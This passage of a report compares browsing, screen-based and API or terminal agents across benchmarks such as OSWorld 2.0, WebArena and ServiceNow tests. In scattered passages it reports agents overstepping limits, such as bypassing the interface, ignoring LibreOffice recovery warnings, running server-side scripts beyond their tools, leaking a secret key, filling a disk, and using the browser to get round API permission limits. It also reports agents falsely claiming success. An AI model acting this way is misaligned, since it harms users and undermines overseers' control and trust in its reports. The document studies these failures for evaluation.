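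Peng includes safety information in the principle because of this danger. That part of the principle has the least evidence. The experiment varied the documentation but not the safety information, so it doesn't show whether risk labels would make agents more careful.

### What missing commands cost an agent

Even a complete API is of little use to an agent until somebody builds a tool for it. Google Calendar had an API for years before chatbots could use it. Stein notes that an unofficial MCP server for it appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Such a tool can also leave out functions that the API offers.

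*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions on desktop software by comparing agents that use the screen with agents that use a command-line interface (CLI). It set 440 tasks in 18 programs, including LibreOffice, the audio editor Audacity and the diagram editor draw.io. Screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, type and scroll. Command agents could make changes only through CLI-Anything, a project that wraps desktop programs in commands for agents. Each task had the same goal, starting state and automatic checks for both kinds of agent, and an agent had to satisfy every check to pass.

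The best screen agent used GPT-5.4 and passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent used the newer GPT-5.5 and passed 48.2%, although it was much faster, at 188 seconds per task compared with 456. The difference is larger between agents with the same model:

| Model | Passed with the screen | Passed with commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
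| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

These results don't show that screens are better than APIs. CLI-Anything's commands are not the vendors' own APIs, and they omit a great deal. The rules also stopped command agents from writing code to edit a file directly, which a terminal agent in real use would often do. The command agents were therefore much less free to improvise than the terminal agent that ordered the iPad.

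Zhou and colleagues compared the commands with the test's checks to see how far missing commands explained the result. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 add and repair commands until every check could be satisfied, and ran the tasks again. The pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

Two details of the counting may explain how an agent could pass 48.2% of the tasks with commands that satisfied only 37.6% of the checks. The researchers didn't count a check as satisfied if the commands worked only in some cases. They also appear to have counted each check once, however many tasks used it, and the tasks may have relied more on the checks that the commands could satisfy.

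The 69.3% is an upper bound on how well this agent would do with better commands, because the repairs used the test's own checks. GPT-5.5 could see which file or setting a check would read, then write a command to change it. A developer who builds commands for real users doesn't know what they will ask for, and will miss some of it. But 69.3% isn't a limit on command agents in general, since a better model or permission to write code might raise it. The agent still failed almost a third of the tasks when it had a command for every check, so missing commands weren't the only problem.

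The repairs helped some kinds of work far more than others:

| Work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
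| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web browser | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The drops were only three tasks in documents and two in spreadsheets, so they may be due to chance. The web browser result also rests on few tasks, but the screen agent's lead there is large, and the repairs did not reduce it.

Surprisingly, the command agent did better at visual design even before the repairs. When the task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system with named shapes and connecting lines, every command agent completed it by adding the shapes and lines as data, while every screen agent failed. The screen agents that the researchers describe ran out of steps with most of the diagram unfinished. This is evidence that an API can suit visual work. The screen agents did better at adding four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity. They all managed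 it through the menus, but the command agents had no reliable way to save labels in the project.

The researchers also examined 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind. They attributed 93.8% of the command agent's failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. In one run, the agent had to relabel four objects in the design program FreeCAD, but the command couldn't read FreeCAD's own file format. Other failures came from missing defaults that the graphical interface would have set. For example, an agent asked to add a sphere labelled "Planet" also gave it the internal name "Planet", but the test checked for FreeCAD's usual internal name, "Sphere".

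The screen agent had access to every feature but often couldn't use the software correctly. In 61.3% of its failures it got the procedure wrong, for instance by doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too soon. In the other 38.7% it couldn't find the right menu or control. The researchers acknowledge that these categories overlap, because an agent that doesn't know the procedure may also look in the wrong menu. Some failures happened because the agent didn't check the result. In another Audacity task, it created the right labels, went through the export dialog and reported that it had finished, but there was no exported file.

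Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to tell the screen agent which menus and dialogs to use and in what order. GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. It still had to click the right control each time, notice what had changed on the screen, and complete a long series of actions without a serious mistake.

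## How a browsing agent works and where it fails

Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to change the delivery address on an order that hasn't shipped yet. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives address changes as an example of a task that is hard to do through a public API, because the change may depend on a shopping cart that exists only in the current browser session. The agent therefore has to find the order on the shop's website, edit the address and save it.

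### Changing the address

The agent starts by opening the page that lists the user's orders. Many sites send an almost empty page first and fill it in a moment later, so an agent that reads too early may find no orders and tell the user there are none. If the login has expired, the agent gets a sign-in page instead and has to ask the user to log in again.

The program that drives the browser then reduces the page to something the model can read. BrowserGym, a common toolkit for web agents, extracts the accessibility tree from Chrome, drops elements with no accessible content, and writes each remaining element as a line with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym also removes unlabelled containers, which turns grouped content into a flat list. If a page has an "Edit" link for the billing address and another for the delivery address, the model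 may get two identical links without the containers that showed which address each belonged to.

The agent could edit the wrong thing by choosing the wrong link. It could also change the default address in the user's account, which affects future orders but not this one. The site would accept the change and show a success message. If the shop has redesigned its pages since the model was trained, the agent may look for the order's address under a menu that no longer exists.

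Next the agent clicks, but the page may have changed since its last screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a hotel-booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving, which a person would close without thinking. The agent saw the close button in a screenshot and chose the right position, but the pop-up had moved by the time the click arrived.

After the click, the agent has to wait for the page to respond. The OSWorld 2.0 software pauses for three seconds after every action, which wastes time on a fast page and may be too short on a slow one. Even with this pause, 13.9% of the actions the agents chose were waits.

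Finally, the agent has to check that the shop saved the address. A form can look submitted when it isn't, for instance if the site rejects the postcode and puts the error message above the visible part of the page. The safest check is to reopen the order and read the address. Agents often skip such checks. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent read the rules for an expense claim, compared the amounts with bank charges and submitted the claim without checking that every field and supporting document was right.

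### HTML, accessibility tree or screenshot

The model can receive a page in three main forms, and each leaves something out:

| Input | What it can leave out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, the page's source code | How the page looks on screen, unless the developer adds layout information | Far more tokens than the other two |
| Accessibility tree | Images, layout, and controls that the site's developers didn't label | Time to build the tree, and sometimes thousands of tokens per step |
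| Screenshot | Anything outside the visible area, link addresses, and properties such as whether a field is compulsory | Image processing at every step, and clicks that depend on exact positions |

Developers can shorten the tree further. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes two versions of the tree for the same shop-administration page. The shorter version gives little more than each element's name, while the longer one also marks required fields and buttons that open menus. An agent filling in an address with the shorter version might not discover that the phone number is required until the form rejects its first attempt.

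The tree also depends on how well developers have labelled the page. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines because their developers never did the extra work. The paper notes that some agent designs therefore combine the tree with a screenshot.

Giving an agent both a screenshot and the tree doesn't always help. In *ProjGuard* (2026), adding the tree to a screenshot raised Claude Opus 4.5's task completion rate from 61.5% to 68.0% but left GPT-5.2's at 59.0%. Both models did worst, at 56.4%, with a screenshot that had numbered labels drawn over its elements. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested adding screenshots to the tree. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 12.5% of calendar tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with both, a difference small enough to be chance.

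Model strength may explain some of this. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared the tree with fuller HTML and found that more capable models made better use of the extra detail. A developer who trimmed pages for a weak model may therefore need to retest that choice after switching to a stronger one.

The extra information also takes time to produce. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that building the tree was slowest in programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice, because the tree includes hidden elements as well as visible ones. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering phones, desktops and the web, uses only screenshots for its main results because every device can produce a screenshot, but not every application offers a clean tree. OSWorld 2.0 also gives its agents screenshots, so its scores may understate what an agent could do with the tree on a well-labelled website.

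### How errors add up

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from an error, its chance of finishing a task with *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ. If the agent instead repairs half its errors, each step effectively succeeds 99% of the time:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 30 | 55% | 74% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |
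| 318 | 0.2% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 when taking one action at a time, and fully completed 13.9% of the tasks. That is much better than the predictions in either column. This may be partly because its steps succeed more than 98% of the time, but the formula also makes two assumptions that don't hold for real agents.

It treats every error as fatal, but many are harmless. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. It also treats errors as independent, when they tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands one task at the start may get dozens of later steps wrong, then make no errors on another task. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks with no errors.

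Agents still put little effort into repairs. Yuan and colleagues found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the agents' activity for every model. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and carried on regardless. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agents were working, but the agents often stuck with decisions they had made under the old rules. The agents could mostly click and type well enough, but they had trouble keeping track of what the task required. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that screen agents failed more often on procedure than on finding the right control.

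Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. These results come from models available in June 2026, and newer models have done better overall.

Length is only one source of difficulty. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents (an average partial score below 0.3) and only 11.1% were easy. Moving pop-ups and edits that need a visual check were among the things that people found easy and agents didn't.

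Browsing agents also have trouble with tasks that involve more than one site. Jiang and colleagues cite an IBM agent that completed 61.7% of tasks on WebArena, a set of self-contained test websites, but only 35.4% of those that spanned several sites.

### Current results

Agents have nearly mastered the short desktop tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which take people a median of about two minutes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks in the original set. By August 2026, the best system had scored 90.2% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% using only screenshots, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

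OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host. The software checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The all-or-nothing score is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average credit per task. An agent could get a high partial score for finding the right order and filling in the new address, even if it never clicks Save and the parcel goes to the old address.

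These are some of the leading results as of late November 2026, with an older one for comparison. They come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and from Steel.dev, a company that supplies browsers for agents and collects published scores:

| System | Who ran the test | All-or-nothing | Partial | Differences in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% | Highest of two entries at maximum effort |
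| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own control software |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% | Offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not given | 69.2% | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release of the benchmark |

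The best all-or-nothing score has roughly doubled since June. The exact ranking is much less certain. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 13 points apart on the all-or-nothing score, with no explanation. Snorkel AI and Simular both helped build the benchmark. The offline subset has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), so scores on it aren't directly comparable with scores on the full set. Neither leaderboard has a score for Claude Fable 5.2, the newer model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

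The all-or-nothing score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it in its chart. This score can be harsh, because one wrong field in a long task counts as a complete failure. The partial score is better for comparing agents that rarely finish, but it can rank agents differently. In Snorkel AI's run, Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but a lower all-or-nothing score.

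OSWorld 2.0 let agents write code as well as click, and in the June tests terminal commands made up about a quarter of their actions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. A browsing agent without a terminal might do worse on the same tasks.

The best-known test on live websites is Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks (83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard) on 136 sites. Browser Use, a company that makes browsing agents, claims a 97% success rate. The three sample tasks in Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* all involve finding information, such as legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary. A score on such tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent can change an address or pay for something, because it then has to alter a record correctly.

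Researchers can't inspect a live site's database, so a person or another model has to judge from the agent's actions whether it succeeded. Scores depend heavily on the choice of judge, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that created the benchmark, asks people who use automatic judging to use the model o4-mini and to show it the agent's actions but not the agent's own account of them. In a comparison cited by *WebForge* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, agreed with human judges only 68% of the time.

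Few of the newest scores have been independently confirmed. Princeton's Online Mind2Web leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability. Earlier claims held up poorly when Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced the Online Mind2Web benchmark in 2025. Leading agents scored far lower on it than their developers had reported on WebVoyager, which also uses live sites.

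Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on the company's own set of 100 live-web tasks, 12 points ahead of the next model. The tasks include filling in forms and working with downloaded files, so this score may be a better guide to ordinary web work than the 97%, but it is still from a vendor's test of its own software.

### From test copies to live sites

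OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites because live ones change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't be reset to the same state for every run. An agent working for a real user has to deal with all three problems. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that mock websites have a narrow range of designs and controls, and that saved copies of real sites severely limit where an agent can go.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) compared results on its simulated sites with results on 70 tasks on real ones:

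| Model | Real sites | Simulated sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 48.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 36.8% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 3.4% | +2.3 |

On live sites, the two stronger models' success rates fell by about a third, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The live tasks differed from the simulated ones, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than from the live web. Some sites also blocked the agents, so a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out.

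A fairer test of one cause keeps the tasks the same and adds the faults of the live web. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this by simulating network errors, server failures and unexpected pop-ups on three existing benchmarks, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL. Success rates fell significantly on all three. Real sites don't fail all the time, so the drop for an actual user would depend on how often these faults occur.

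Tests on live websites go out of date. *WebForge* cites a check in which 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark, had expired within a year. If a shop has stopped selling the item in a task, even a perfect agent will fail.

### Repeating the same task

An agent that changes an address correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, even with the same instruction and model. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

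They also ran three models three times on each task, and repeated the test with cosmetic changes to the environment and with clearer instructions:

| Model | Average of single runs | All three runs | All three, cosmetic changes | All three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

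Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeds on 70.2% of attempts, and on 61.2% of tasks it succeeds three times in a row. If it had the same chance of success on every task, the second figure would be about 35%, so it must solve many tasks almost every time and others almost never. A user could therefore learn which tasks to trust it with, at least while the website stays the same. Cosmetic changes alone lowered its score by 5.5 points, a statistically significant drop.

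Clearer instructions helped all three models, though the gain for Kimi was small. The researchers used the test's scoring code to write these instructions, so ordinary users can't expect the same benefit. But a user can say "change the address on this order only, and leave my account address alone", which rules out one of the more likely mistakes.

Removing the randomness from a model's output was a less reliable fix. It made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less consistent.

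An agent's average score can stay the same even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice, working from screenshots. It scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and the same number went from fail to pass.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

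Each OSWorld run begins from the same saved state, so a failed attempt does no lasting damage. On a real site, any changes made by a failed attempt remain when the agent tries again. An agent can safely repeat a price search until it succeeds, but if it repeats a purchase, it may order the item twice.

If the connection drops just after the agent clicks "Place order", clicking again may charge the user twice, and giving up may leave the user without the order. As with the calendar event, the agent first has to check whether the order went through. It can look in the order history or the user's e-mail, though a new order may take a minute to appear there.

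The benchmark results above don't show how often agents place duplicate orders. The closest evidence comes from OSWorld 2.0, which checked some of its tasks for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, with a secret key left in one of its files. Deleting the file wouldn't help if someone had already copied the key. Another agent found that the computer had about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

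Agents also took risks when something got in their way. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs. In one run, an agent facing an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. On a shop's website, an agent that bypasses the visible interface could skip the page that asks the user to check an order before paying.

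An agent can reduce the risk by asking the user before it takes a step it can't reverse, but models don't always ask when they should. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can answer questions. In one task, the agent must apply for a document that supports a US student visa, but the financial evidence is missing. In some of the weaker runs, the agent submitted the form without the evidence instead of asking.

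## Choosing between the API and the browser

An agent with both an API and a browser must choose between them, once per task or at every step. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first comparison of the two on the same websites. They tested a browsing agent, an API agent and a hybrid agent, all running GPT-4o, on the 812 tasks in WebArena, the set of self-contained test sites. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%.

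### The same websites with and without a browser

Most of WebArena's sites run on widely used open-source software that already has an API. The researchers also rated how good each API and its documentation were:

| Site | Endpoints | Quality | Browsing agent | API agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
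| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit clone | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks on two sites | | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

For the map and the Reddit clone, which have fewer than 100 endpoints each, the researchers put the full documentation in the agent's prompt. The Reddit clone originally had no documentation, so GPT-4o wrote some from the site's source code. For the larger APIs, the researchers gave the agent a short description of each endpoint and a tool for looking up its full documentation.

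In one GitLab task, agents had to count the commits (saved changes) that a user called SaptakS made to a project. The browsing agent logged in and opened the project's list of commits, but SaptakS's were far down the page. It ran out of steps while scrolling and concluded that there were none. The API agent wrote three lines of code to request the commits and count those by SaptakS. That count is correct only if the reply contains every commit. APIs often split long lists into pages, and the researchers warned the agent in its prompt to look at all of them.

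Whether the endpoints covered the tasks mattered more than how many there were, since the API agent got its best result on the map, which had 53. Adding a browser hardly helped where the API was good. Nearly all of the hybrid agent's advantage over the API agent came from shop administration and the Reddit clone. In one administration task, the agent had to delete negative reviews of a product, but the API had no endpoint for reviews. The hybrid agent used the API to find the product's page, then deleted the reviews in the browser.

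The Reddit results depend on endpoints that the researchers wrote. The clone came with 18 endpoints, and they added 13 more, including one for voting on posts, which raised the API agent's score from 9.4% to 18.9%. They say they did this without looking at the test's tasks. An agent on an ordinary website can't count on anyone adding endpoints for it. The hybrid's Reddit score also differs between versions of the work. The project page for *Beyond Browsing* gives 28.3% on Reddit and 35.8% overall, while its results for every other site match those in the later paper.

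The browsing agent was also a weak baseline. Song and colleagues' table includes another group's web agent that scored 35.5%, well above their API agent. Their results show that an API helped GPT-4o more than a basic browser did, but they don't establish how an API compares with a good browsing agent.

In a random sample of 100 tasks, 50 could not be solved with the APIs alone. Of the other 50, the API agent completed 33, made faulty calls in 11 and misunderstood 6. Peng's coverage figure of 71.5% comes from products with better APIs than some of these sites had.

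The API agent also cost far more per task than the browsing agent, at $1.20 compared with $0.10, and the hybrid cost $1.40. Much of the API agent's cost came from reading long lists of endpoints. In tests with newer models, browsing has become the more expensive option.

### Three kinds of agent on business software

Bechard and colleagues tested agents on 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow, which companies use for support tickets and equipment requests; 192 on GitLab; and 207 on ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and staff records. One agent had ready-made tools from public MCP servers, one had a browser, and one had a terminal for calling the platforms' APIs. None had documentation in the main test.

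| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The costs are averages per task. The terminal was clearly more successful than the browser only with Gemini. With the other three models, its advantage was that it cost less.

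All the researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms, so they have an interest in how well agents can automate it. They have published their code and tasks. The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks come from benchmarks built for browsing agents, so the researchers probably didn't pick them to favour the terminal. However, they removed ambiguous wording and the starting address from the tasks and checked success against the platform's records, so the scores can't be compared directly with Song and colleagues' results.

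One pass through the main test cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the browsing agents. The researchers could afford to repeat only parts of it. Scores in those repeats had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.2 points, so the one-point gaps between browser and terminal are too small to show which works better.

Weaker models struggled more with the browser. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, completed 46.1% of the tasks with a terminal and 25.0% with a browser, and Qwen 3.6 27B completed 54.5% and 34.8%. A developer using a cheap model therefore has a stronger reason to prefer the API than the main results suggest.

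The better route for repeated work also depends on the model. ServiceNow's 330 tasks consist of 33 types with ten variations each, such as different names or dates. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent handled all ten variations for 45.5% of the types, compared with 15.2% for the browsing agent. With Opus 4.6, the browsing agent did better, at 48.4% compared with 40.6% for the terminal agent. Even the best of these agents failed at least one variation in more than half of the types, which would discourage a company that wants to stop supervising a recurring job.

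### Why 83 tools did worse than seven

The agents with ready-made tools did worst on ServiceNow, where they had the most tools. These are the ranges across the four models:

| Platform | Ready-made tools available | Success with them | Success with the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% |

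Each ServiceNow tool does one narrow job, and none can order from the service catalogue, read a dashboard chart or create a hardware record. Gaps like these made 210 of the 330 tasks impossible with the tools alone. ERPNext's tools can create, read or update any type of record, so the tool that creates an invoice can also create a supplier. They cannot delete records, which ruled out ten tasks.

Missing tools explain only part of the difference. On the 120 ServiceNow tasks that the tools could in principle do, Sonnet 4.6 completed 24.2% with the tools and 75.8% from the terminal. A tool for creating support tickets might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields that the API accepts, so an agent using it can't complete a task that needs one of the others.

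Comparing 83 tools with seven also means comparing two platforms with different tasks, and agents did much better with GitLab's 81 tools than with ServiceNow's 83. The researchers therefore ran a more controlled test, replacing the ready-made tools with a single tool, `api_call`, that sends any request to the platform's API. The agent supplies the method, address and contents, and the tool adds the login details. The agent had no terminal, files or documentation.

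With this one tool, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all tasks at $0.15 each, slightly more than with the terminal and at about a quarter of the cost. Its success rate on ServiceNow rose from 11.5% to 72.6%. Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% of all tasks at $0.25 each. An MCP server could offer a tool like this, so the poor results come from how developers divided up the API, not from MCP itself.

The terminal may still be worth its extra cost on larger jobs. An agent can write a loop that updates 50 records in one command, where `api_call` would need 50 separate calls. It can also save a long reply to a file and read only the relevant part. The tasks in this test were too small to show much benefit from either.

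Narrow tools are easier to control, but they didn't fully restrict what these agents could do. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent that lacked a suitable tool used another tool to create a script on the server, then ran it to get the data. Such a script can do anything the agent's credential permits, and it is harder to audit than an ordinary API request.

### Where the browser does better

Bechard and colleagues also divided the tasks into 18 categories and averaged the results over the four models. In 11 categories, the difference between browser and terminal could be due to chance. These are the other seven:

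| Category | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow: creating records with forms | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| ServiceNow: ordering from the catalogue | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| ServiceNow: sorting lists | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| ERPNext: chains of dependent steps | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| ServiceNow: impersonating a user | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| GitLab: social actions, such as following a user | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| GitLab: reading and listing information | 74.9% | 67.6% |

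Impersonation, which lets a ServiceNow administrator act as another user, is the clearest case for using the browser. It depends on the browser session. A browsing agent can open the user menu and pick a name, but a terminal agent would have to capture the session's cookies and send them with later requests. None of the terminal agents worked out how to do this.

A browser also lets an agent read values that a page calculates and displays. A browsing agent can read a figure from a dashboard chart, while a terminal agent has to query the underlying records and redo the calculation, and may get a different answer because of rounding. Even so, browsing agents were no more accurate on the 40 dashboard tasks, with 36.2% correct compared with 39.1% for terminal agents.

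The shortcut did help with GitLab's commit counts. GitLab displays totals for each contributor, so the browsing agents could read a number that the terminal agents had to work out from the project's history. The reverse happened with SaptakS, where the browsing agent scrolled through the individual commits. For the same kind of question, the better route can depend on whether the agent finds the right page.

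Visual editors are the only case in which Bechard and colleagues think the API offers no reliable route. Their example is ServiceNow's Flow Designer, where people build automated workflows by arranging steps on the screen. A user might want a workflow that looks up one employee's urgent tickets every day and e-mails him the details. A browsing agent can build this in the editor, but the public API has no equivalent. None of the 729 tasks involved such an editor, so the test doesn't show how often browsing agents would succeed with one.

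### What hybrids gain, and how they choose badly

Sonnet 4.6 completed 188 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks both from the terminal and in the browser. It completed another 55 only from the terminal and 51 only in the browser. An agent that always picked a route that worked would therefore have completed 294 tasks, or 89.1%.

No real agent could expect to reach that figure, because some of the differences between the two agents' results are luck, which even a very good chooser can't predict. GPT-5 mini got a different result on 17.3% of the ComponentBench tasks when it attempted them again, and the two ServiceNow agents got different results from each other on 32% of theirs. The tests are too different to calculate exactly how much of the 32% is luck.

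Hybrids with both a terminal and a browser fell well short of it:

| Model and tasks | Terminal | Browser | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ServiceNow | 73.6%, $0.78 | 72.4%, $4.49 | 72.1%, $3.02 |
| Sonnet 4.6, all three platforms | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.0%, $1.94 |
| Opus 4.6, ServiceNow | 79.1%, $1.94 | 77.6%, $4.21 | 83.0%, $2.57 |
| Opus 4.6, all three platforms | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 81.4%, $2.22 |

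Adding a browser made Sonnet nearly four times as expensive on ServiceNow without helping it complete more tasks. Opus gained about four points there and cost roughly a third more.

Sonnet's main problem was overusing the browser. It was prompted to prefer the terminal for creating, updating and querying records, yet 82% of its tool calls on ServiceNow were browser actions. That percentage overstates the problem, since a task takes more calls in the browser than in the terminal. But Sonnet used the terminal for little besides creating records. To filter a list, it often took 30 to 50 actions in the page's filter menus and ran out of turns. The terminal agent could write the filter into a web address with a few API calls.

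Song and colleagues' hybrid agent made the same mistake on GitLab. When asked for the e-mail address of a project's most active contributor, it tried only the browser and ran out of steps, while the API agent got the answer with one call.

An agent may ignore tools even when told to use them. *Screenshots or Tools* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on 309 desktop tasks, first with only the screen and then with MCP tools as well. The tools raised the success rate of the version that reasoned in text before acting from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the other version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version that did not reason first tended to ignore the tools, invent names for them, or stop too early and claim success.

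The reasoning version also called a tool in only 23.9% of the tasks where one could have helped. For the media player VLC, tools were available for 16 of the 17 tasks, but it never called any.

Pushing an agent to use its tools more often doesn't ensure that it uses them well. When Fan and colleagues rewarded a model during training for calling tools, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which it did so rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. An agent also has to know what a tool does and which arguments the tool needs.

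Saved notes might help agents choose better between the API and the browser. When Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent keep notes from one task to the next, its ServiceNow success rate rose from 73.6% to 77.0% and its cost fell from $0.78 to $0.44. Most of the notes concerned field names and calls that don't work as expected. The researchers suggest that notes could also record which tasks need the browser, though they haven't tested this.

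### Fallback as a procedure

Bechard and colleagues recommend starting with the API and using the browser only for the kinds of task that suit it. *PhoneHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for phones, follows a similar rule. The agent prefers a reliable command or tool, and hands over a limited part of the task to tapping and swiping when there isn't one. For a web task, the full procedure could look like this:

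1. Check whether the API supports the action. If it clearly doesn't, as with a visual editor, go straight to the browser.
2. Make the API call, with an identifier chosen in advance if the API accepts one, to avoid duplicates.
3. Read the record back and compare it with everything the user asked for.
4. If something is wrong, find out why. Correct a badly formed request and try again. If the server refused permission, ask the user. If the API lacks the feature, move to the browser.
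5. Before clicking anything, check what the API attempt has already changed, and do only what is left.
6. Check the final result again.

The refusal in step 4 needs separate treatment because the user's browser session may permit what the API credential was meant to prevent. An agent that opens the browser after every error will sometimes bypass a deliberate limit.

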